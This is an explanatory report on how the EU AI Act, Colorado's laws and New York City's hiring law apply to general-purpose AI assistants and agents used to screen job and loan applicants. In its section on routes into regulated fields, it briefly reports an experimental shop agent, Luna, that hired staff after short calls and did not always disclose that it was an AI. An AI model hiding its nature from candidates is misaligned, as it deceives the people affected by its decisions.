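# How laws written for scoring systems apply to general-purpose AI models

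## What the laws were written for and what language models changed

The European Union, several US states and some cities regulate software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, medical care, schooling or a public benefit. These consequential decisions include both whether a person gets something and on what terms. Most of the laws' drafters had in mind scoring models, which do a single task and turn fixed inputs about a person into a score, a rank or a class. Employers and others now use general-purpose models for the same work. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Whether an older law applies to such a model often depends on a phrase written before these models were in common use.

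Nearly all of these are sector laws, which impose duties when someone uses a system in a named field or for a named kind of decision, such as hiring or credit. Frontier laws impose duties based on a model's computing power or capability, or its developer's size, regardless of what anyone uses the model for. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three US states that had enacted such laws by August 2026.

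### How a scoring model works

Credit scoring is the clearest example of the older design, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, built a scoring model and published every step. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), staff took the credit records of 301,536 people from TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, along with 312 summary facts about each person, such as the age of the oldest account. They divided the possible values of each fact into bands. A statistical procedure then gave each band a number of points based on how well people in that band later paid their debts. A person's score is the sum of the points for the bands they fall into. MathWorks, which makes software for building such models, describes a scorecard as a lookup table.

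Here is a small invented one, with a pass mark of 600.

| Fact about the applicant | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | 2 years or less | 100 |
| | 3 to 7 years | 180 |
| | 8 years or more | 260 |
| Accounts 90 or more days late | none | 400 |
| | one | 200 |
| | two or more | 0 |
| Share of card limit in use | under 30% | 240 |
| | 30% to 70% | 150 |
| | over 70% | 40 |

An applicant with a five-year-old account, no late accounts and half the card limit in use scores 180 + 400 + 150 = 730, and the lender approves the loan. A second applicant, identical except for one late account, scores 180 + 200 + 150 = 530, and the lender refuses. Anyone who has the table can see that the late account lowered the score by 200 points and that this is the only difference between the two.

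The total also has a definite meaning. The Federal Reserve scaled its scores to be 1,000 times the estimated probability of good payment, so a score of 730 would mean a 73% chance. Payment counted as bad if, within 18 months, at least one account fell 90 days behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, charge-off or collection. Because the staff had records from the start and end of those 18 months, they could measure how well the score separated the people who paid from those who did not.

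The procedure added a fact only if it improved the prediction by more than a set amount. It kept only 19 of the 312, spread over three scorecards for three groups of borrowers. On the card for people with two accounts or fewer, having five or more public records and derogatory accounts took 425 points off the total. Commercial models use larger samples and more scorecards, and their builders add judgement to the statistics, but the design is the same. Before anyone applies, the builder decides which facts go in, what each is worth, what form the output takes and which outcome it predicts.

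That regularity makes scoring systems easier to define in law. Regulation B, the US rule against discrimination in lending, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). According to the trade site BankersOnline, the drafters faced the problem of defining these systems in the mid-1970s, when credit scoring was young, and wanted the definition only to govern how a scoring system may take account of an applicant's age.

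### A model with no fixed task

For decades, machine learning models were still built for one purpose each. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how each new task required a new labelled dataset and a new model. A model could be narrow even within its task. The paper cites a system that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another.

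Developers of general-purpose models don't have to name a purpose, such as lending or hiring, before or during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they begin with pre-training, in which a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections as it makes mistakes. Post-training then rewards preferred answers and penalises poor ones. The user supplies the task later, in ordinary words.

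Suppose the lender gives such a model the second applicant's bank statements and a letter explaining the late account. The model can process both, although the scorecard has no band for a letter. The model can reply with one word or three paragraphs, and if the lender asks for a score between 0 and 1,000, it will produce one. But a 730 from the language model would not mean what 730 means on the Federal Reserve's scale, because nobody fitted the model to 18 months of repayments or defined the "bad" outcome the score is supposed to predict. The lender could test the model's scores against past loans to see how well they predict repayment. That would be extra work for the lender, but it is already part of building a scorecard.

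People usually use AI models as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A product like ChatGPT, which keeps the underlying model's wide range of uses, is a general-purpose AI system.

### Four routes into a regulated field

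A credit score usually involved two companies. TransUnion built its TransRisk score to predict trouble on existing credit accounts, and a lender used it for that. With general-purpose models there can be three. The developer, which the EU AI Act calls the "provider", makes the underlying model or system. An integrator builds a product for a particular field on top of another company's model. The deployer, such as an employer or a bank, uses that product in its own work. The affected person is the applicant, borrower, tenant or patient.

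In the simplest route, a worker pastes the material into a public chat assistant, with no integrator involved. HireVue, which sells hiring software, polled more than 4,000 HR leaders and employees worldwide. HRD's *Use of AI tools in hiring surges among HR leaders globally* reports that 72% of HR professionals used AI every week, up from 58% in 2024, and 61% used ChatGPT. Résumé screening was the most common use of AI in HR departments, at 35%. These are answers to separate questions, so they do not show how many people screen résumés with ChatGPT. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports the same figure, 35%, for screening or ranking applications in a 2026 Resume Genius poll of 1,000 US hiring managers. Both companies have products to sell, and neither 35% figure separates general assistants from dedicated software, but together they suggest the practice is not rare.

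LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is an example of an integrator's product. A recruiter uploads a job description and the hiring manager's notes, and the product uses them to produce a list of qualifications and then a list of candidates from LinkedIn profiles, according to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*. LinkedIn presents it as a tool that keeps the recruiter in the loop. The AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents* records that the product calls one or more external language models through a programming interface. The company that trained the model may see only the requests sent to it.

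A company can also adapt a model itself, for example by downloading one whose parameters are publicly available and continuing its training on the company's own files. This is called fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of further training on a large collection of radiological images. The same report estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning one DeepSeek model reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the original training. A bank that could never develop its own language model can therefore afford to fine-tune an existing one to assess loan applications.

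Agents go furthest because they can take a hiring process from the advertisement to the offer. An agent is a system that carries out a chain of actions with little or no human direction. Andon Labs, a company that studies how agents fail, let one called Luna run a shop in San Francisco. Luna wrote a job listing, posted it on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful, Good Morning America reported. Some offers followed a single call of five to 15 minutes, and Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless the candidate asked, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. At a café in the same series of experiments, the lead agent also screened the résumés, according to Fortune (2026). If the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026)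 is right, Luna ran on models from Anthropic and Google, and a system error led to an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. This is not yet ordinary business. Andon Labs itself employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay, and people reviewed the agent's later recommendation to dismiss a worker.

The same company can fill more than one role, and a role can stay empty:

| Route | Developer | Integrator | Deployer |
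|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | nobody | the recruiter's employer |
| Product for the field | the maker of the external model | LinkedIn | the employer that subscribes |
| Own adaptation | the maker of the downloadable model | nobody separate: the bank does this work | the bank |
| Agent | Anthropic and Google | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

### When the drafters wrote

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Aspen Digital notes that the Commission organised the proposal around a system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider has designed and presented it. The list of high-risk uses included recruitment, and Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* quotes "screening or filtering applications" from that entry. New York City was considering a bill on hiring tools at the same time. The bill dates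 from February 2020, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, and the council passed it on 10 November 2021. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues recount that its popularity surprised EU legislators. They could still change the Act, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models before publishing it in July 2024. New York's law was already finished, and it took effect on 1 January 2023, a month after ChatGPT appeared.

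As of December 2026, the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems used in hiring and credit do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay was partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

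Knowing about language models did not always help the people who drafted AI bills after 2022. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It expressly covered both narrow and general-purpose systems, and would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI had a "material impact" on someone's access to a job or a service. Because the bill also covered small choices leading up to a final decision, an employer who drafted a job description with a language model might have had to complete an assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan are critics of use-based rules and read the bill as broadly as possible. They acknowledge that a court might have called that result absurd, and that such assessments could be reasonable for a system that decides loan applications. Even so,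 a general assistant can be used at any point in the process, not just at one known point like a scorecard.

### Two hundred applications

A recruiter might give a general assistant all 200 applications for a post, together with the job advertisement, and ask for the best ten. The assistant returns ten names with a couple of sentences about each. The recruiter reads those ten files, invites the ten applicants to interview and rejects the other 190 without opening their files.

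A scoring model for the same job would have given points for criteria such as years of experience and qualifications, and produced a total for each of the 200 applicants. Here the only criterion is "best", which nobody defined, and the other 190 applicants have no score. If the recruiter had asked for a mark out of 100 for every applicant, the assistant would have supplied 200 marks, so the form of the output depends on how the recruiter phrases the request.

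The case has three variants, all with the same applications, underlying model and shortlist of ten. In the first, the recruiter uses a public assistant on an ordinary subscription, and its developer never learns of the vacancy. In the second, the employer has bought a hiring product that an integrator built on the model and advertises for shortlisting. In the third, an agent draws up the shortlist and sends the 190 rejections before anyone at the company has looked at an application.

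Whether a sector law reaches any of these, and with what effect, depends on five working parts:

1. The definition of the covered tool, which may take in any software that someone uses to rank applicants or only software that a company offers for that purpose.
2. The degree of influence that triggers duties. A recruiter chose whom to invite in two of the variants, but only from the names on the list.
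3. The assignment of roles among the developer, the integrator and the employer.
4. The duties themselves, such as bias audits, notices and explanations, some of which presuppose something like a points table.
5. Liability, meaning who has to answer for it if one of the 190 lost the job for an unlawful reason.

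## How the EU decides whether a general assistant is high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, as described in the developer's manuals, advertisements and technical documents. These descriptions initially matter more than a recruiter's prompt. The intended purpose of a scorecard sold to lenders is easy to identify. But the developer of a general assistant may have named no particular use, or may have promised help with everything, and regulators and the software industry disagree about how to classify the assistant in those cases.

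### From AI system to listed use

A product is a high-risk system if it is an AI system, it has an intended purpose, and that purpose includes a use that the Act treats as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) explain each condition with examples. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, expects the authorities that enforce the Act to start from them, so a company that disagrees with them should keep a record of its reasons.

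Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A chat assistant easily meets this definition because the ten names it gives the recruiter are a recommendation and its sentences about each applicant are content. Older scoring software could have more trouble meeting the inference requirement, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system qualifies.

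Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence is the information the provider supplies in instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. A developer can therefore foresee a use of its product without intending it.

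The last step offers two ways in. Article 6(1) covers systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices, or are such products themselves, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, a list grouped into eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The European Commission calls the list exhaustive. The Commission can add to it, but only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and only if the new use meets conditions in the Act. The list matches the usual consequential decisions unevenly:

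| Decision about | Entry in the Act |
|---|---|
| A job | Point 4(a): recruiting or selecting people, including targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates |
| A loan | Point 5(b): evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score |
| Insurance | Point 5(c): assessing risk and setting prices, for life and health insurance only |
| A public benefit | Point 5(a): deciding who is eligible for essential public assistance |
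| Schooling | Point 3(a): admitting people to institutions or assigning them |
| Medical care | Point 5(d) for emergency calls and dispatch; medical devices come in through Article 6(1) |
| A home | No entry for private renting |

Point 4(a) is broad. The European Commission counts any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential as evaluation, whether it is a qualitative judgement or a score. A tool is covered if it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by laying out a shortlist, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. Converting applications into another file format, or displaying someone's employment history unaltered, may not be covered.

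Developers have to classify their systems before putting them on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Promising that a human will make the final decision does not change the classification, although Article 6(3) exempts some systems that play only a minor part in a decision. A listed use doesn't have to be the system's main one. For the entries about evaluating people, the Commission asks whether that use is among the system's intended purposes.

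### A test made for products with one use

The EU's test for whether a system is high-risk comes from product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for, shows before selling it that it is safe for that use, and answers to market surveillance authorities afterwards. An inspector can test a lift, for example, against its stated use. A scorecard fits the same process because its builder sets its task in advance.

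A developer has to classify a general assistant before anyone uses it, but the user decides its purpose after the sale and can change it from one prompt to the next. Two of the European Commission's examples show why this makes classification difficult. The Commission would exempt a tool that only drafts job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a human recruiter has already fixed, since it has little effect on anyone's chances. It would classify a tool as high-risk if the tool worked out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the post. These tools would be classified differently if they were sold separately, but a chat assistant can do either job, depending on the prompt.

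*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, later amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems that developers intend for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the developer has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban just by calling its product a general image generator. The Act has no such test for hiring or credit, where a general assistant counts as high-risk only if one of the listed uses is part of its intended purpose.

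### What paragraph 12 would do

The European Commission tries to make the purpose test work for general assistants in paragraphs 11 and 12 of the draft guidelines. In paragraph 11, it asks developers to describe the envisaged use clearly, with "no ambiguity regarding its scope", and to set out the contexts if there are many. Paragraph 12 covers developers who don't provide such a description.

The Commission will treat a system as high-risk if its developer's materials present it as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will then consider high-risk uses part of the system's intended purpose, "in particular" where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant materials include the instructions, sales materials and technical documents named in Article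 3(12), as well as contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the article does not name.

Under the paragraph, a statement that customers may not use the system for high-risk purposes is not enough to exclude those purposes if the developer's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" effectively provides for them or promotes them. Developers should describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials. Summaries by two law firms, DLA Piper (2026) and Freshfields, both highlight this point about terms of service.

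Article 3(13) classes a foreseeable use outside the intended purpose as misuse. But if the developer has set no consistent limits, paragraph 12 makes foreseeability a reason to treat the use as part of the intended purpose.

Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission is more cautious about inferring purpose from capability. A footnote to the recruitment section discusses systems that compare bids for contracts. Such a system could in theory be used to choose between self-employed people, which point 4(a) covers, but the Commission would not call it high-risk "just because" of that theoretical capability. It would be high-risk if it ended up selecting or excluding the person rather than the bid. The two passages are compatible if capability is evidence of purpose only when the developer has left the purpose open, as a developer does by advertising an assistant for everything. A bid-comparison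 tool already has a stated purpose.

Paragraph 12 doesn't limit this result to hiring. The same reasoning extends to scoring borrowers, marking exams and helping officials examine asylum applications, if the assistant can do these things and the developer's materials don't exclude them. The developer would then have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems before putting the assistant on the market, even if no customer ever used it in those ways.

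The draft is less clear about how a developer could keep an assistant out of the high-risk category. Its general principles include no worked example of limits that would be consistent enough, and they focus on what developers write. Training an assistant to refuse requests to rank job applicants would presumably make that use less "feasible", but paragraph 12 does not mention refusals or any other technical block.

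### Whether the developer or the user fixes the purpose

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, asked the Commission on 15 July to revise paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 of the draft guidelines (*Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, 2026). Paragraph 90 denies an exemption to components of larger high-risk systems. BSA argues that the three paragraphs together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems.

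BSA argues that developers may be unable to effectively control or see how customers use a general product, and that they rely on contracts and documentation to tell customers the limits. It wants those limits to count towards the classification and asks for examples of when they would be consistent enough. It would keep a system out of the high-risk category if the developer clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for a high-risk use. BSA considers that a customer who then chooses to use the system for a high-risk purpose has changed its intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, that customer can take on the provider's duties.

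But an employer who uses an assistant to rank job applicants changes its purpose only if that purpose did not already include ranking them, which is the point in dispute. If the developer sold the assistant for any task at work, the Commission can answer that the employer has not changed its purpose.

BSA also argues that a general-purpose system cannot meet the high-risk criteria when it is put on the market, which is when the developer must classify it. But classification depends on intended use, not actual use, and the Commission says a system need not be in use at all. So this argument also works only if "general-purpose" does not already include the listed purposes.

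The wording of the Act partly supports each side. Article 25 refers to general-purpose AI systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected some general assistants to stay outside the category. Paragraph 12 allows this, provided that developers write the limits into all their materials. Article 3(12) refers to a "specific" context that the provider has specified, and it is hard to argue that a developer who promises help with any task has specified the screening of job applicants. However, the same article expressly counts promotional materials as evidence of purpose, and "any task" includes screening applicants.

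The Commission's approach also helps hold competitors to the same rules. If vague marketing kept a product out of the high-risk category, a company that openly sold a hiring tool would have duties that a competitor could avoid by describing the same abilities in general terms.

Paragraph 12 therefore looks well founded when a developer advertises a listed use on its website but forbids it in the terms. It looks weaker when the developer has never mentioned hiring, credit or any other listed use, because the Commission then has to infer an intention from general language and from what the system can do. A court might not accept that inference.

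If the paragraph remains, some developers may respond by excluding uses such as hiring in everything they publish. Employers who used the assistant for hiring anyway would then be responsible for that use, which is roughly what BSA wants. But the developer would have to stop selling to recruiters, which could be expensive because many of them already use general assistants.

The Commission will often apply its own reading. Under the AI Omnibus, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has exclusive power to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both the system and the model. There are exceptions, particularly in sectors with their own supervisors. The AI Office would normally supervise a chat assistant from the company that trained its model. National authorities would supervise a company that builds a hiring product on an unrelated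 company's model, as well as most employers that use either the assistant or the hiring product.

### The recruiter's assistant under three sets of terms

Suppose again that the recruiter gives a public assistant 200 applications and asks for the best ten. The European Commission and BSA agree that this is a listed use. The Commission names shortlists as an example, and BSA, which wants a narrower definition of recruitment, would still include tools that directly support screening decisions about individual candidates. The classification then depends on the developer's materials, as three invented versions show.

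In the first case, the developer's website offers "help with any task at work", and neither its terms nor its documentation mention hiring. This meets both conditions in paragraph 12. The assistant can clearly produce a shortlist, and polls of HR staff make this use easy to foresee. On the Commission's reading, the assistant was high-risk from the day it went on sale, so its developer had the provider's duties and the employer was a deployer. On BSA's reading, the assistant was not high-risk when it went on sale, and the employer took on the provider's duties by using it to choose applicants.

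The case is hardest when only the acceptable use policy forbids customers to use the assistant for employment decisions, while the developer's website still promises help with any task at work. The Commission would probably say that the materials do not limit the assistant consistently. The developer could reply that a general slogan does not promote using the assistant for hiring, and that under paragraph 12 an exclusion is disregarded only when the rest of the presentation provides for or promotes the excluded use. BSA would count the exclusion in the developer's favour.

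Most of the doubt would disappear if the developer published a ready-made prompt for shortlisting CVs on its website, because it would then be promoting a use that its own policy forbids. Paragraph 12 directly covers that situation. BSA's position would also be hard to defend, because Article 3(12) itself refers to promotional materials.

In the last version, the developer rewrites its website to present the assistant as a tool for writing, coding and research. It also rewrites the sales materials, terms and documentation to state that customers must not use the assistant to screen, rank or evaluate job applicants, and to exclude the other Annex III uses just as concretely. The assistant should then stay outside the high-risk category on either reading. If the recruiter still uses it for the shortlist, that use is foreseeable but outside the intended purpose, and the employer may take on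 the provider's duties under Article 25.

The prompt, the model and the shortlist are the same in each case, so whether the developer had to prepare the assistant for this use before selling it depends only on the marketing and terms.

The purpose of a hiring product built by an integrator is clear, because the integrator advertises it for shortlisting. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include almost the same case, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces rankings such as "top 5 candidates", which recruiters can override.

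The agent that draws up the shortlist and sends the rejections may or may not be high-risk. The Commission would assess linked components, expressly including agents, as a single system if someone has configured them to serve a listed use together. A company that sets up an agent to run its hiring has therefore assembled a high-risk system. If the recruiter instead tells a general-purpose agent to fill the post, the classification depends on how the agent's developer presents it, as it does for the chat assistant.

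### The timetable and the missing final guidelines

The dispute over paragraph 12 has no immediate effect on developers because the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. Under Article 113 of the Act, which the European Union amended on 8 July 2026, the classification rules and duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that qualify as high-risk through product safety law. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* puts the delays at sixteen and twelve months, respectively.

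The delay in technical standards matters to developers because a company that follows an officially published EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026. It covers how providers manage quality, and the other standards were still in preparation that month.

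The guidelines are unfinished too. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, a month longer than it had first planned, and Secure Privacy reports that it promised a final version by the end of the year. In September the Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Paragraph 12 is therefore still as the Commission proposed it in May, and it is not yet known whether the industry's objections will change it. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could affect how much responsibility falls on a customer who puts a general assistant to a listed use.

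Some products will be exempt from the duties even after December 2027. The adopted EU text ties the cut-off for systems already on the market to the new dates of application, so a hiring tool that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 will come under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The draft guidelines still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, and BSA asked the Commission to align it with the postponement.

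A scorecard could run unchanged for years under that rule, but developers of general assistants regularly replace the model while keeping the product's name. The amended article does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

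## How US states define the covered tool

Under the EU's rules, a developer classifies its product before anyone uses it. Colorado's legislators instead based coverage on the use of a tool in a decision about a person, so an AI assistant could be outside the law until an employer used it to choose between applicants. But they also wrote exclusions for general tools, and the newest exclusion depends on marketing, configuration and terms of service, much as the EU's test does.

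Colorado has defined the covered tool twice in two years. *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk artificial intelligence systems". Before the state enforced it, legislators replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Governor Jared Polis signed the new act on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### An exclusion that excluded nothing

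The 2024 act defined an AI system much as the EU does, as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A system was high-risk if, "when deployed", it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Any AI-generated content about a person could be a substantial factor if someone used it as a basis for the decision. How a system was marketed did not affect whether it was high-risk, and its intended purpose mattered only for the exclusions, which covered systems meant to perform a narrow procedural task or to detect patterns in earlier decisions.

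Colorado's legislators knew about general-purpose models. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), a committee amendment to the bill, mentioned them in a definition of synthetic digital content. The enacted definitions did not mention them, but one exclusion seems to describe a chat assistant. It covered technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information, make recommendations and answer questions, provided that a use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content.

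The chat exclusion appeared in a list with calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets. Any listed technology lost its exclusion if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Because this was also the test for a high-risk system, the exclusion applied only to assistants that were not high-risk anyway. An assistant that met the test could not use the exclusion, whatever its policy prohibited.

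### Why xAI said the act covered Grok

A company that wants to challenge a law before anyone enforces it must show that the law arguably covers what it does. xAI, which makes the language model Grok, therefore had a reason to argue that Colorado's law covered it when it sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described Grok as a general-purpose model that people use for everything from emails to business data. It added that HR staff can use Grok to screen and summarise résumés, mortgage brokers to speed up underwriting, and healthcare providers to help review medical images. xAI argued that Grok was high-risk because customers used it to make consequential decisions or as a substantial factor in them. The company considered itself a developer under the act, but not a deployer.

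xAI called the range of covered systems "near boundless". It had an interest in reading the act broadly, since a broad reading supported both its right to sue and its argument that the act was vague. Still, the text supports its main point. Grok could become a high-risk system because of what customers did with it, and xAI's own terms could not prevent that. The consequences for xAI were somewhat narrower than the definition suggests, because a developer's duty to take reasonable care covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses".

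Most of the complaint was about the Constitution rather than the definition. xAI made six claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a public record of the case. They rest on four arguments:

- Free speech: choosing training data, fine-tuning a model and writing its standing instructions are editorial decisions, so a duty to guard against discriminatory output would force xAI to make Grok express the state's views.
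- Interstate commerce: the act protected every Colorado resident, even when the developer and the decision were elsewhere. xAI has no office in the state.
- Vagueness: the act did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system".
- Equal protection: the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted uses of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI considered discrimination that the state happened to favour.

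An executive order in December 2025 had criticised the act by name and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power to regulate AI. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It argued that employers and other deployers would find disparities between groups in a system's outputs and, fearing liability, adjust the system by race or sex to remove them.

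The court has not ruled on any of these arguments. On 27 April it paused the case at the parties' request, and Colorado replaced the act less than three weeks later.

### What counts as ADMT

The 2026 act defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output can be a prediction, a recommendation, a ranking, a score or "other information". The technology no longer has to infer anything or be AI. A lender's scorecard qualifies, and so does a language model that reads 200 applications and returns ten names.

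Most of the act's duties apply only to "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology used to materially influence a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A system that infers how to generate outputs | Any technology that computes an output from personal data for use in a decision about someone |
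| Link to the decision | Makes it or is a substantial factor | Materially influences it |
| Chat tools | Excluded unless they were in fact a substantial factor | Excluded if they meet two conditions about purpose and policy |
| Summarising tools | No exclusion of their own | Two overlapping exclusions |
| Spreadsheets | Excluded unless they were in fact a substantial factor | Excluded only if they need human analysis and use no machine learning or language model |

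The new act mentions large language models only in its exclusions for spreadsheets. An ordinary spreadsheet that an employer uses to add up interview marks is outside the definition. If the employer installs an add-in that sends each row to a language model and returns a rating, the exclusion no longer applies.

The covered fields are education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The Colorado General Assembly dropped legal services, which had been in the 2024 act. Unlike the EU's list, Colorado's includes private renting and every kind of insurance.

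Colorado's act covers employment more narrowly than the EU's recruitment entry. It applies only to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, while the EU entry can also cover choosing between self-employed people. The Colorado act also excludes advertising, so it probably does not cover a tool that decides who sees a job advertisement, though it does regulate shortlisting. It excludes search too but does not define it, so the maker of a product that finds candidates from a job description might argue that the product only searches. That argument would be weak if the product also ranked the candidates, because the act expressly includes rankings among ADMT's outputs.

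Several exemptions narrow the fields that the act covers. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the act except when they make employment decisions. The act's main provisions do not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance automatically count as compliant in their insurance business, but not when they hire staff.

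### When a summary becomes an assessment

The act has two exclusions for summaries. One removes a tool from the definition of ADMT if an individual uses it "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. The other covers the action of summarising, organising or presenting information for human review, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision.

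The tool exclusion ends with the phrase "for human review of administrative processing", where the drafters may have meant "or" instead of "of". Taken literally, the exclusion might apply only when someone is checking administrative work, which would make it much less useful to a recruiter.

The recruiter might ask the assistant for a half-page summary of each of the 200 applications, in the order they arrived, and then read every summary before choosing whom to interview. Both exclusions seem to describe this kind of work. If the recruiter asks for the best ten applicants instead, neither exclusion applies, because the assistant has selected and recommended people.

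A request to list each applicant's strengths and weaknesses against the job advertisement is harder to classify. The assistant might write "limited experience of managing people" about an applicant who never used those words, which is an inference. If the recruiter rejects everyone with a similar note, the inference has influenced the outcome, and the exclusion for summarising would no longer apply. But the employer could still argue that the recruiter used the assistant solely to summarise, so it was never ADMT.

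If that argument succeeded, the safeguard against inferences would have little effect, because an employer could present an assessment as a summary. A court could avoid this by limiting "summarise" to restating what the applicant wrote. The European Commission's draft guidelines similarly distinguish showing an employment history unaltered from assessing the applicant.

The word "solely" should also refer to the specific task, not to everything a person does with the assistant. Otherwise, a recruiter who asked for neutral summaries would lose the exclusion by later using the same assistant to make a shortlist.

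### Who "a person" is

The new exclusion for chat tools has lost the exception that made the 2024 version useless. It covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. A tool must also meet two conditions:

1. It is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision.
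2. It is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits the use of generated content in such a decision.

A tool that meets both conditions is not ADMT, even if its output leads to someone's rejection. Whether a tool meets the condition about purpose depends on whom "a person" includes.

The developer would like "a person" to mean only the tool's supplier. Suppliers do most of the contracting, advertising and marketing. On this reading, a developer could keep its assistant outside the act by never promoting it for consequential decisions and prohibiting that use in its policy. But an employer that broke the policy and used the assistant to reject 190 people would also benefit, because it would not have used ADMT and would owe them none of the notices the act requires.

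Other parts of the act weigh against the developer's reading. In the liability section, the Colorado General Assembly used almost the same list of verbs but wrote "by the developer", so it presumably meant something wider by "a person". Under the same section, an employer remains responsible when it uses an ADMT in a way the developer did not intend, which implies that a tool used this way can still be ADMT. Developers also need the exclusion less than it might seem, because their disclosure duties already apply only to uses for which someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool.

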